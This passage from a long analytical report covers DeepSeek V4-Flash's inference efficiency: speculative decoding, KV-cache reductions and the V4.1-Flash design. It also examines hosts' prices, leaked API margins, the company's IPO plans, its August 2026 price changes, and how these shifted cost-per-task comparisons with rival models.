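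If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a draft of five tokens yields an average of 3.7 tokens per pass. At 50%, it yields 2.0. Code and mathematics gain more than conversation because they are more predictable. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, DSpark used drafts of seven tokens and produced 5.6 tokens per pass on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on chat.

Drafting all the tokens at once is fast but can produce nonsense, because each position is a separate guess. If both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, the draft might read "of problem". DSpark does most of the computation for all five positions in parallel, then uses a very small component to adjust each choice to fit the token before it.

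Checking a token that the large model then rejects wastes computation that could have served another customer. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each token is to be accepted and drops the unlikely ones when the servers are busy. With fewer than 200 simultaneous requests, V4-Flash checked about four to six tokens per request, and the number fell as traffic increased.

DeepSeek tested DSpark on live customer traffic to the April preview against its earlier system, which drafted only one token. At the same total output, each user received text 60 to 85% faster with DSpark. When every user had to get at least 80 tokens per second, the same machines produced 51% more text in total. If the cost of the machines stayed the same, each output token would cost about a third less to produce.

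The paper also reports a 661% gain at a minimum of 120 tokens per second. The old system could hardly serve anyone at that speed, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a typical speed-up.

DSpark went into service two weeks after the April preview, so it was not a new saving in July. Its draft module has three mixture-of-experts layers. If they are the same size as the main model's layers, they have about 19 billion parameters, which is nearly all of the difference between the published sizes of 284 and 304 billion.

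China Telecom independently tested DSpark on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, using a different 285-billion-parameter model. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that speculative decoding made text generation 2.67 to 3.77 times as fast. The gain is probably larger than DeepSeek's because DeepSeek compared DSpark with a system that already drafted one token.

### Which savings rest on measurements

| Saving | Figure | Basis | Outside evidence |
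|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per token, compared with V3.2 at a million tokens | 10% | DeepSeek's estimate | The count from the published designs agrees |
| KV cache, compared with V3.2 at a million tokens | 7% | DeepSeek's estimate | An outside breakdown of V4-Flash's cache fits the design |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast | DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips | Public code for Nvidia chips |
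| DSpark | 60 to 85% faster for each user | DeepSeek's live traffic | *TeleChat to Xing4*, with another model |
| Four-bit weights on future chips | A third more efficient | Theory | None |

*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* gives an outside breakdown of the cache. For 32 requests of 64,000 tokens each, it lists 14.1 gigabytes for the CSA layers, 0.34 for the HCA layers and 0.18 for the windows. That is about 7 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or about 4 in DeepSeek's more compact format, close to the 3.5 calculated above.

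Both vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, run V4's attention with their own code, so the design works outside DeepSeek. In April, LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, reported up to three times the throughput on long texts after moving part of the CSA cache to main memory. These tests confirm that memory limits how many long requests a server can handle. None of them compares V4-Flash with V3.2 on the same machines, which would be the best check on DeepSeek's two estimates.

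Multiplying the percentages together doesn't give the cost of serving the model. The 10% figure refers to arithmetic, but the speed of a real server also depends on memory and on how many customers use it at once.

### How V4.1-Flash shrank the cache further

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, needs 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the reduction mainly to sharing entries between layers and storing them at 4 bits.

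In V4-Flash, every CSA and HCA layer has its own cache entries, which come to about 5.4 per token across the whole model. In V4.1-Flash, 38 of the 40 layers share four sets of entries. Three sets serve the first half of the model, each with one entry for every two tokens, and one set serves the second half with one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes including its index key, compared with 640 in V4-Flash's CSA layers. V4.1-Flash therefore has a much smaller cache, even though it merges fewer tokens into each entry.

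In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to read a prompt. Most input tokens pass through only the first 20 layers, and the second half of the model gets its cache entries directly from the output of layer 20. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion for both. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. But the new model's weights take up more memory, because it has 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in lookup tables.

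Very long texts add less work than before. Later layers in the second half search about 16,000 positions that an earlier layer picked out, instead of the whole text. According to DeepSeek, computation per output token rises by a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to one million tokens. In the count above, V4-Flash's computation per token rises almost fourfold.

The cache that DeepSeek keeps on disk between requests shrank even more, to about an eighth of its former size. V4-Flash's saved windows took up nearly half the space, and rebuilding them exactly from about 5,500 tokens took too much computation in practice. V4.1-Flash keeps the windows in memory for only a few minutes. If one is missing, the system reprocesses just the last 128 tokens, which gives an approximate result.

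DeepSeek reports that this approximation hardly affects the answers. LMSYS (2026) tested a related shortcut in the second half of the model, which also reprocesses only the last 128 tokens of a prompt. With it, the model processed prompts 1.56 times as fast on eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1.37 times as fast on four GB300 chips. The model solved AIME mathematics problems correctly in 453 of 480 attempts both with and without the shortcut. These problems are only a few sentences long, so the result is weak evidence for long agent sessions, where an approximation error would have more time to spread.

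## Whether the launch price covered the cost of serving the model

V4-Flash's launch price very probably covered what DeepSeek spent on running it. Other companies sold access to the same model at about the same price or less, and DeepSeek's margin on API sales was above 80%, according to figures leaked to the press. The evidence is weakest for cached input, because no other host charged so little for it.

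Customers pay a price per token, and DeepSeek pays for the chip time, electricity and data-centre space needed to serve it. DeepSeek also paid for salaries and months of training to develop the model, and those costs don't depend on how many tokens it sells. A company can therefore profit on every token and still lose money overall, as DeepSeek apparently did in 2026. If it lost money on each token, more customers would increase the loss and it couldn't sustain the price.

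### What other hosts charged

With a closed model, outsiders have to guess the serving cost. V4-Flash has open weights, so any company with suitable chips can sell access to it without having paid for its development. If several hosts keep charging a given price for months, serving the model presumably costs them no more than that.

The table gives early prices per million tokens from DeepInfra, SiliconFlow, Doubleword and Fireworks. The last column shows what the 50-call agent session from the section on caching would cost at those prices.

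| Host | Date | New input | Cached input | Output | 50-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Launch | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| DeepInfra | 31 July | $0.09 | $0.018 | $0.18 | 8.0¢ |
| SiliconFlow | 11 August | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | 12.4¢ |
| Doubleword | 25 August | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 | 8.6¢ |
| Fireworks | Before 25 September | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | 12.4¢ |

All four charged the same as DeepSeek or less for new input and output, and two charged about a third less. For cached input, they charged six to ten times as much as DeepSeek.

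These prices lasted into late November, when CloudPrice's *DeepSeek V4 731 Flash* listed Together AI at $0.14 and $0.28 and Baseten at $0.13 and $0.26. By then, DeepInfra had cut its price for new input to $0.06. Artificial Analysis gives the median across hosts as $0.14 and $0.28, the same as DeepSeek's launch prices.

OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, also publishes what customers pay. On 4 December, the average price, weighted by each host's share of the tokens, was about 4.6 cents per million input tokens, including cached input, and 25 cents per million output tokens. About 68% of the input came from the cache. At that hit rate, DeepSeek's launch prices would have averaged 4.7 cents for input, so these hosts were earning roughly what DeepSeek had earned per token at launch. DeepSeek's own hit rate was probably higher, which would have lowered its income per input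 token.

V4-Pro does much worse on the same test. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026) lists output at $2.60 per million tokens, three times the $0.87 that DeepSeek charged before the August price rise. Hosts' prices alone might suggest that DeepSeek had been selling V4-Pro below cost.

### How far to trust the hosts' prices

Hosts can sell at a loss too. DeepInfra had just raised $107 million from investors, and one host on OpenRouter was advertising 70% off. A temporary subsidy probably doesn't explain why many companies charged similar prices over four months, but it could explain any single company's price.

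Batch prices aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. Doubleword charges $0.05 for new input and $0.09 for output if the customer will wait up to 24 hours, because it can run that work on machines that would otherwise be idle. Even its real-time price is weak evidence of what serving the model costs, since it offers only limited real-time capacity.

American hosts can buy Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China, so their costs may be lower than DeepSeek's. But they may also have fewer customers per machine, which would raise their costs.

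Some hosts follow DeepSeek's price list. By 7 September SiliconFlow had raised its prices to $0.22 for new input and $0.66 for output, the same as DeepSeek's new off-peak rates. Its costs can hardly have more than doubled in a month. A high price therefore shows little about costs, and the lowest prices that last are better evidence.

The $0.028 that many hosts charge for cached input probably has a similar origin. DeepSeek itself charged 0.2 yuan, about $0.028, until it cut the price by 90% on 26 April, two days after the preview came out, according to 雷达财经's *DeepSeek涨价，“价格屠夫”梁文锋“收刀”* (2026). Hosts may have copied the original price and never changed it.

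For agents, whether the launch price covered the cost depends on what DeepSeek spends to serve cached input. If new input and output cost DeepSeek as much as DeepInfra charged for them in July, they take up 2.0 of the 4.0 cents that the 50-call session brings in. That leaves 2.0 cents for 3.3 million cached tokens, so DeepSeek at least breaks even if those tokens cost it no more than $0.006 per million. That limit is about twice what DeepSeek charged for cached tokens, but only a third of DeepInfra's price.

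A rough estimate of the storage cost suggests DeepSeek can stay below that limit. A million tokens take up about 7 gigabytes on disk, including the saved windows. If disks cost 20 cents per gigabyte and last five years, storing those tokens for a day costs less than a tenth of a cent. DeepSeek earned 0.28 cents each time an agent reread them, and an agent may do so dozens of times in a session. The estimate leaves out the servers and network that load the data, but it makes a very low cached price plausible.

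### DeepSeek's revenue and margin

The revenue figure that circulated with the launch comes from a 14 July report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited three unnamed people as saying that API sales had brought DeepSeek's annualised revenue to between $400 million and $500 million. On 3 August 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* repeated the figure and added a gross margin above 50%, also from unnamed sources. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

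In late August, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue for January to July at 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), citing two people who knew the accounts. The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* relays that report's margins of 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% for the whole company. DeepSeek made a net loss of 715 million yuan over the same months.

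The free chatbot probably accounts for most of the gap between the two margins. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, and its app has no ads. If the API brought in all 475 million yuan, serving it cost about 81 million. The company's total direct costs were about 263 million, which leaves 182 million yuan ($27 million) for everything else.

V4-Flash was on sale for only the last day of that period, but the April preview had the same size and price, so it should have cost about the same to serve. The reported margin also covers V4-Pro and older models, and serving all of the models together cost 17.1% of API revenue. Even if the April preview accounted for that entire cost, it would have lost money only if it brought in less than 17.1% of the revenue.

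Such a small share seems unlikely. At an annual rate of $400 million to $500 million, one month brings in $33 million to $42 million, about half of the seven-month total. Most of the revenue must therefore have come late in the period, when the V4 models were on sale, unless the annualised figure rests on an unusually good week. In the week of the official release, V4-Flash ranked first on OpenRouter, with 7.22 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro ranked fourth. But V4-Pro cost about three times as much per token, so V4-Flash's share of revenue was smaller than its share of use.

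The margin has other weaknesses as evidence. The figures are unaudited, reached the press while DeepSeek was looking for investors, and depend on how DeepSeek accounts for its chips. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* reports that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the seven months, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Revenue and net loss imply total costs of only about 1.2 billion yuan, so DeepSeek can't yet have counted most of that spending as a cost. Companies normally spread the price of chips over several years. The API margin will fall if DeepSeek uses many of the new chips to serve customers and revenue doesn't keep pace.

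The same article compares the 82.9% with margins of 39% at OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and 40% at Anthropic in 2025. This overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are company-wide and DeepSeek's company-wide margin is 44.6%.

DeepSeek had reported a similar result for its older models. In early 2025 it put the cost of serving V3 and R1 for a day at $87,072 and the theoretical revenue at $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. DeepSeek called this a 545% profit over cost, which equals a gross margin of 84.5%. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stressed that the calculation assumed all use was billed at R1's price, although much of it was free. The figure therefore can't be used to measure the company's profit, but it is still relevant to whether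 the listed price exceeded the serving cost.

### Preparing to sell shares

DeepSeek relied on Liang's personal wealth until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion from outside investors. Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026) attributes the change to surging computing costs. By September, DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). It then closed a second round of $15 billion, nearly double its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (October 2026). Jornal de Brasília's *DeepSeek capta US$ 15 bilhões em nova rodada de financiamento* (2026) says the company aims to list in early 2027.

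The listing rules give DeepSeek a reason to want many users. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) describes guidance that the Shanghai exchange issued in June for developers of large AI models. These companies can list without making a profit, but they must show that a model is in large-scale use and disclose figures such as user numbers and API calls. Low prices help DeepSeek show large-scale use and report higher figures. A listing would also require a prospectus with audited accounts, which would be much better evidence of DeepSeek's margin than anonymous reports.

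### Competing explanations for the low price

The best-supported explanation for the low price is the model's efficient design. Any host that runs V4-Flash gets the same savings in computation and memory, which explains why unrelated companies could match DeepSeek's prices for new input and output. The design doesn't fully explain the price of cached input, which also depends on DeepSeek's own disk storage.

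Spare capacity at night may have helped DeepSeek offer the launch price, but it can't have been the main reason. The launch price applied around the clock. Since 17 August DeepSeek has charged half price outside Beijing's working hours, a period that includes the whole American working day, to encourage customers to shift their work. Even this off-peak price was 50% higher than the launch price for new input and 125% higher for output, according to calculations in 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026).

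There is little evidence that cheap electricity or Chinese chips explain the low price. Together AI and Baseten, both American companies, charged about the same. DeepSeek has tested its software on Huawei chips, which shows that it can use them but not that they are cheaper. It is also reportedly designing its own chip, but 字母榜 notes that this usually takes 18 to 24 months, too long to have affected prices in July.

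DeepSeek may have wanted market share as well as profit. It cut prices in April and May, and by mid-August V4-Flash handled 11.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, 55% more than in the week of its release. Morgan Stanley warned on 9 August that competing on price alone would squeeze Chinese companies' margins and leave less money for their next models. But Liang told investors in September that raising revenue was not a priority, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. A company can seek market share by accepting a smaller profit per token, and an 82.9% margin leaves plenty of room for that.

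A chip shortage best explains why the launch price didn't last. On 4 August the coding tool OpenCode reported that V4-Flash was short of capacity because of unprecedented traffic, and users complained that DeepSeek's API was almost unusable that morning. 雷达财经 also cites a Chinese government institute's estimate that demand for AI computing in China grew by 417% in the year to early 2026, while effective supply grew by 128%. When customers want more than a company can serve, it can raise prices even if its cost per token hasn't changed, so the August price rise is not a sign that DeepSeek had been selling below cost.

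### Development costs and the dispute over rivals' outputs

DeepSeek's gross profit from API sales was far too small to pay for development. It was about 394 million yuan in seven months, compared with 11 billion yuan of spending on infrastructure. In September, DeepSeek was using more than 70% of its computing power to train new models, and investors were paying for most of it.

American companies say that DeepSeek also saved on development by training on their models' answers. DeepSeek openly uses distillation to combine its own specialist models, but the companies object to it using answers from their models, which their terms forbid. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million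 exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's researchers had answered part of the charge during the peer review of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that could include AI-generated text. That reply doesn't cover V4. Critics of the American companies also pointed out that those companies had trained on other people's work without permission.

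Both accusations predate V4's release, and outsiders can't tell whether they apply to V4-Flash because DeepSeek has not disclosed its training data. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. At 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 32 trillion in V4-Flash's initial training. But post-training uses far less text, and good examples of reasoning or tool use can matter much more there.

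The cost of serving a token does not depend on where the training data came from, so the accusation would not change it even if true. It would affect the comparison with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose prices have to help pay for their makers' research, because part of the price gap would reflect work that DeepSeek used without paying for it.

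## How DeepSeek changed its prices and what that did to the comparison

DeepSeek kept V4-Flash's launch price for 17 days after the official release. From 17 August 2026, output cost 2.4 times as much off-peak and 4.7 times as much during Beijing's working hours. The average benchmark task had cost about 3 cents, and at the new prices it would cost an estimated 6 or 7 cents off-peak and 12 to 14 cents at peak. That was still a small fraction of Claude Fable 5's $3.15, but V4-Flash was no longer clearly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna.

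### Every price change since April

The table lists V4-Flash's prices in dollars per million tokens, with its successor's in the last two rows. The last column gives the calculated cost of the 50-call agent session used earlier.

| Date (Beijing time) | What DeepSeek did | Cached input | New input | Output | 50-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Released the April preview | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 12.4¢ |
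| 26 April | Cut cached input to a tenth | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| 22 May | Made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| 29 June | Announced double prices for peak hours | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| 6 August | Warned of a large price rise | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| 17 August | New tariff, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 8.2¢ |
| 17 August | New tariff, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | 16.5¢ |
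| 10 September | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 5.8¢ |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 11.5¢ |

For agents, the price cut on 26 April mattered more than the rise in off-peak prices in August. The session still cost a third less at August's off-peak prices than in the first two days after the April launch.

The May change affected only V4-Pro. DeepSeek had been offering a 75% discount that was due to expire at the end of that month, then removed the end date, so new input stayed at $0.435 instead of $1.74 and output at $0.87 instead of $3.48. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) found that some price trackers still listed the old V4-Pro prices in August, which were four times the actual ones.

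DeepSeek's August off-peak prices for V4-Flash are 0.05 yuan per million tokens of cached input, 1.5 yuan for new input and 4.5 yuan for output, and peak prices are double. In dollars, off-peak prices rose 57% for new input and 136% for output, slightly more than in yuan, because DeepSeek's dollar prices worked out to 14 cents per yuan in April and nearly 15 cents in August.

Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported price rises of up to 1,100%. That figure is for V4-Pro's cached input, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan at peak. V4-Flash's largest rise was 400%, also for cached input at peak.

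The new prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. DeepSeek (2026) gave the time in its English announcement as 16:00 UTC on 16 August, so some reports use that date.

### Whether peak prices already applied on 3 August

The June surcharge, which would have doubled DeepSeek's prices at peak hours, seems never to have taken effect in its original form, and the launch price seems to have applied all day until 17 August. If so, the 3 cents in Reuters's comparison applied at all hours. China Daily's *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (2026) reported on 6 August that DeepSeek "currently applies" peak pricing, but on the evening of 5 August Zieminski read on DeepSeek's price page that the company would "soon adopt" the surcharge and would announce the date separately. Caixin also described the earlier V4-Pro prices as flat.

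### DeepSeek's reasons

In a June email to customers, DeepSeek said its peak-hour surcharges were meant to distribute resources better and make the service more stable (quoted in Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August DeepSeek again said it wanted to allocate resources more sensibly and encourage customers to move work to quieter hours.

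These are good reasons for charging more at peak than off-peak, but they don't explain why the off-peak output price also more than doubled. DeepSeek said of that increase only that it was updating its prices now that both official V4 models were out. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told 北京商报 that large customers moving to the official models could slow the service for everyone, and that a higher price was one way to prevent this. His explanation fits the capacity shortage users had reported at the start of the month.

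DeepSeek had charged by time of day before. In February 2025, when daytime demand was straining its servers, it introduced discounts of up to 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Chinese time (Chen, *AI by night*). It ended them that September (DeepSeek, *Important Update*, 2025).

### When the peak price applies

Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) gives the hours without mentioning weekends, and in early August DeepSeek planned to apply them every day. DeepSeek's September tariff limits them to Monday to Friday. Under that tariff, 35 of the week's 168 hours are peak hours, so a service with even traffic throughout the week pays about 21% more than the off-peak price on average.

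| City | Peak hours, summer time | Peak hours, winter time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–18:00 | The same |
| Berlin | 3:00–6:00, 8:00–12:00 | 2:00–5:00, 7:00–11:00 |
| London | 2:00–5:00, 7:00–11:00 | 1:00–4:00, 6:00–10:00 |
| New York | 21:00–24:00, 2:00–6:00 | 20:00–23:00, 1:00–5:00 |
| San Francisco | 18:00–21:00, 23:00–3:00 | 17:00–20:00, 22:00–2:00 |

An office in Berlin that works from 9:00 to 17:00 pays the peak price for three of its eight hours in summer and two in winter. American companies pay it mainly overnight, when many of them schedule bulk work. The weekend also follows Beijing's calendar, so Friday evening in New York is off-peak, but Sunday evening is peak because it is already Monday morning in Beijing.

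### The July test run at the new prices

The token counts behind the 3 cents don't depend on the tariff, so it is possible to estimate what the same work would have cost after 17 August. The new cost per task off-peak is

$$c' = c\left(\frac{0.22}{0.14}\,s_{\text{new}} + \frac{0.007}{0.0028}\,s_{\text{cached}} + \frac{0.66}{0.28}\,s_{\text{out}}\right)$$

where *c* is the old cost and each *s* is the share of that cost that went on new input, cached input or output. The three fractions come to 1.57, 2.5 and 2.36. At peak, the result doubles.

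The shares of the Intelligence Index's cost that came from input and output aren't known exactly, so the table uses two assumptions. The simpler one is that the whole cost rises as fast as the price of output. The other is that the shares match those in the 50-call session, where new input made up 41% of the cost, cached input 23% and output 35%. All the figures after the launch column are calculations, and the rivals' costs come from the Reuters report.

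| | Launch price | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the whole run (210 million tokens) | $59 | $139 | $277 |
| Whole run, with input | $72 | $159–172 | $319–343 |
| Cost per task, rising with the output price | 3.0¢ | 7.1¢ | 14.1¢ |
| Cost per task, with the 50-call session's shares | 3.0¢ | 6.2¢ | 12.4¢ |
| Claude Fable 5 as a multiple of V4-Flash | 105 | 45–51 | 22–25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a multiple | 62 | 26–30 | 13–15 |
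| Kimi K3 as a multiple | 29 | 12–14 | 6–7 |

The claim "more than 100 times cheaper" was therefore out of date two weeks after Reuters published it. V4-Flash was still far cheaper than all three rivals in that report, even at peak prices.

The choice of Fable 5 as the rival also favoured DeepSeek. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Index, one point more than Fable 5, at $2.03 per task. That is about 30 times V4-Flash's off-peak cost and 15 times its peak cost.

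### Checking the estimate

By late August, the published cost per task for V4-Flash was 11 cents, which is between the calculated off-peak and peak figures. The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis used peak prices, as it has for other DeepSeek models. For example, it lists the official V4-Pro at its peak rates of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output.

On that reading, the calculated cost was slightly too high. Using the more precise launch cost of 2.8 cents and the shares from the 50-call session gives 11.6 cents at peak, close to the published figure. A change in the measured cache hit rate could explain the remaining difference. DeepSeek halves every price off-peak, so the off-peak cost would have been about 5.5 cents. If Fable 5 still cost $3.15, it was then 29 times as expensive as V4-Flash at peak and 57 times as expensive off-peak.

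### V4-Flash against GPT-5.6 Luna after the rise

The price rise had the largest practical effect on the comparison with Luna. Luna cost either 5 cents per task, the published figure, or 7 to 7.5 cents, based on the 60% gap that Artificial Analysis reported at the release.

During peak hours, V4-Flash cost 11 cents or more, so Luna was cheaper whether it cost 5 cents or 7.5. Off-peak, V4-Flash cost 5.5 to 7 cents, roughly the same as Luna. It was somewhat cheaper if Luna cost 7.5 cents and somewhat more expensive if Luna cost 5.

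Token prices support the result for peak hours. At peak, V4-Flash cost more than Luna's $0.20 for new input and $1.20 for output, and it was cheaper only for cached input. A company in Europe or Asia that used the model during Beijing's office hours could no longer assume that V4-Flash was cheaper.

The price rise applied only to DeepSeek's own API. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a median price across 13 hosts of 7.6 cents per million tokens, for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. DeepSeek charged 5.8 cents for the same mix at launch, which was below that median, and 11.5 cents off-peak after the rise, which was about 50% above it. Agents that repeat more of their input could still pay less with DeepSeek off-peak, because most hosts charged more for cached input, at 2.8 cents per million tokens.

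### V4.1-Flash and the partial price cut

DeepSeek charged the August prices for V4-Flash for just over three weeks. At noon in Beijing on 10 September, it replaced the model with V4.1-Flash and lowered the prices. According to TechNode (2026), the off-peak prices are 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output, and peak prices are double. In yuan, off-peak input costs the same as when V4-Flash came out, while output costs twice as much.

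DeepSeek said the new design let it serve more users at a lower cost and that it was passing on the savings. The pattern of the cuts supports this. The price of cached input fell by 60% from August, new input by 33% and output by only 11%. The new design saves the most on the cache and some on new input, but it uses more parameters than V4-Flash for each output token.

The cached price is now so low that cached input adds little to the cost of running many agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rereads 500,000 stored tokens in each of 100 requests. The rereading costs 15 cents with V4.1-Flash off-peak and $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A real bill would also include new input and output.

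DeepSeek sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1-Flash, so customers got the new model even if they changed nothing. A mid-September bill under the old name is therefore for V4.1-Flash, which may use a different number of tokens than V4-Flash on the same job.

DeepSeek also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September and charge the lower Flash prices. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped the plan before that date. V4-Pro customers who had budgeted for the lower prices would have had to switch models themselves.

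### Why 26 cents cannot be set beside 3 cents

DeepSeek released another version of V4.1-Flash in October. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives its cost as 26 cents per task. That is about nine times V4-Flash's 3 cents from two and a half months earlier, but the two figures are based on different prices, tests and models.

The effect of the prices is the easiest to separate. The 26-cent figure is based on peak prices, and the off-peak figure is 13 cents. At V4-Flash's launch prices, the same tokens would have cost between 6 and 12 cents, depending on how much of the bill was for output tokens. The remaining two- to fourfold difference comes from harder tests, a model that uses more tokens, or both.

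The tests changed several times between July and November:

| Index version | Date | Main change | DeepSeek result on that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | More agent work; first cost per task | V4-Flash: score 50, 3¢ |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Minor update | Official V4-Pro: score 53 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf | – |
| 4.3 | September | Harder command-line tasks; business workflows in place of the banking test | Official V4-Pro: score 36 |
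| 4.3.2 | October | Ten evaluations | October V4.1-Flash: score 45, 26¢ |
| 5.0.1 | November | Nine evaluations in four equal categories | Official V4-Pro: score 23, $1.77 |

V4-Pro fell from 53 to 36 to 23 without any change to its weights. Meanwhile, its cost per task rose about 44-fold, from 4 cents for the preview in June to the $1.77 that Artificial Analysis gives for the official release on version 5.0.1. The largest increase in any of V4-Pro's token prices over that period was twelvefold, for cached input at peak, so prices could explain at most a factor of 12, even if cached input had made up the entire bill. The remaining factor of nearly four must come from longer tasks and a different use of tokens.

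Tasks became more expensive because the evaluations changed. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to the Index in September, gives a model a business project with thousands of source files and allows up to 500 turns per task, compared with 250 for the office work in version 4.1. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on nearly 4,600 pages of documents. Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks about 60% of the weight in version 5.0.1, up from half in version 4.1, and has dropped the multiple-choice science questions, which were cheap to run.

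### The cheapest model on the newest Index

Artificial Analysis lists V4-Flash as deprecated and gives no score or cost per task for it on version 5.0.1 of its Index, so readers cannot use the current Index to check whether V4-Flash would still be the cheapest.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists K2 Horizon and Command A+ as the cheapest models, both at $0.00. K2 Horizon has 375 billion parameters, so running it certainly costs something. The zero most likely means that someone offers the model for free, perhaps temporarily or with usage limits. If all of a model's token prices are zero, its cost per task is also zero, so these two are nominally the cheapest on either measure, though that is of little use to a company that needs a dependable service.

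Meta's Muse Ember is a better candidate for the cheapest paid model from a well-known company. On 9 November Artificial Analysis (2026) called it the cheapest model with a score of 36 and said it cost a third as much per task as Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. Models with lower scores may cost less.

DeepSeek's newer models are far from the cheapest. In October, V4.1-Flash ranked second of 121 large open-weights models on score but 21st of 43 on cost per task. The cost ranking used peak prices, so the model would do better at off-peak prices. In September, when Artificial Analysis published version 4.3, most of the models on the Pareto frontier for score and cost were OpenAI's.

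Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes a separate measure for comparisons over longer periods, the Progress Index, which combines results from many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. The firm uses it to chart how the cost per task has changed for models of a given ability. That chart is a better guide to whether AI is becoming cheaper than a comparison of costs from different versions of the Intelligence Index.

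### How to redo the comparison

A reader who finds a new cost per task for a DeepSeek model can check it against a rival in five steps:

1. **Date.** Take both models' costs from the same chart on the same day. Costs can change without a new test or a new price, as Sol's did in July.

2. **Tariff.** Compare the token prices next to the cost with the provider's current price list. If they differ, use the formula above with the new prices. Artificial Analysis splits each model's cost per task by type of token, which gives the shares that the formula needs.

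3. **Time of day.** If the listed prices are DeepSeek's peak rates, halve the cost to get the off-peak figure. Then add the percentage of the work that falls in peak hours. With 40% of the work at peak, V4-Flash's 5.5 cents in late August becomes 7.7 cents, and Fable 5 costs about 41 times as much.

4. **Index version.** Check that both costs come from the same version. If they don't, no ratio between them means anything, and a small trial with both models on the same tasks is the only reliable substitute.

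5. **Effort setting.** Compare the settings that would actually do the job. Since 13 August, V4-Flash has had low, high and maximum settings, and DeepSeek recommends high for everyday agent work. Most published costs are for maximum effort, so they may be well above what a customer would pay for simpler tasks.

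## How rivals in China and the United States priced against it

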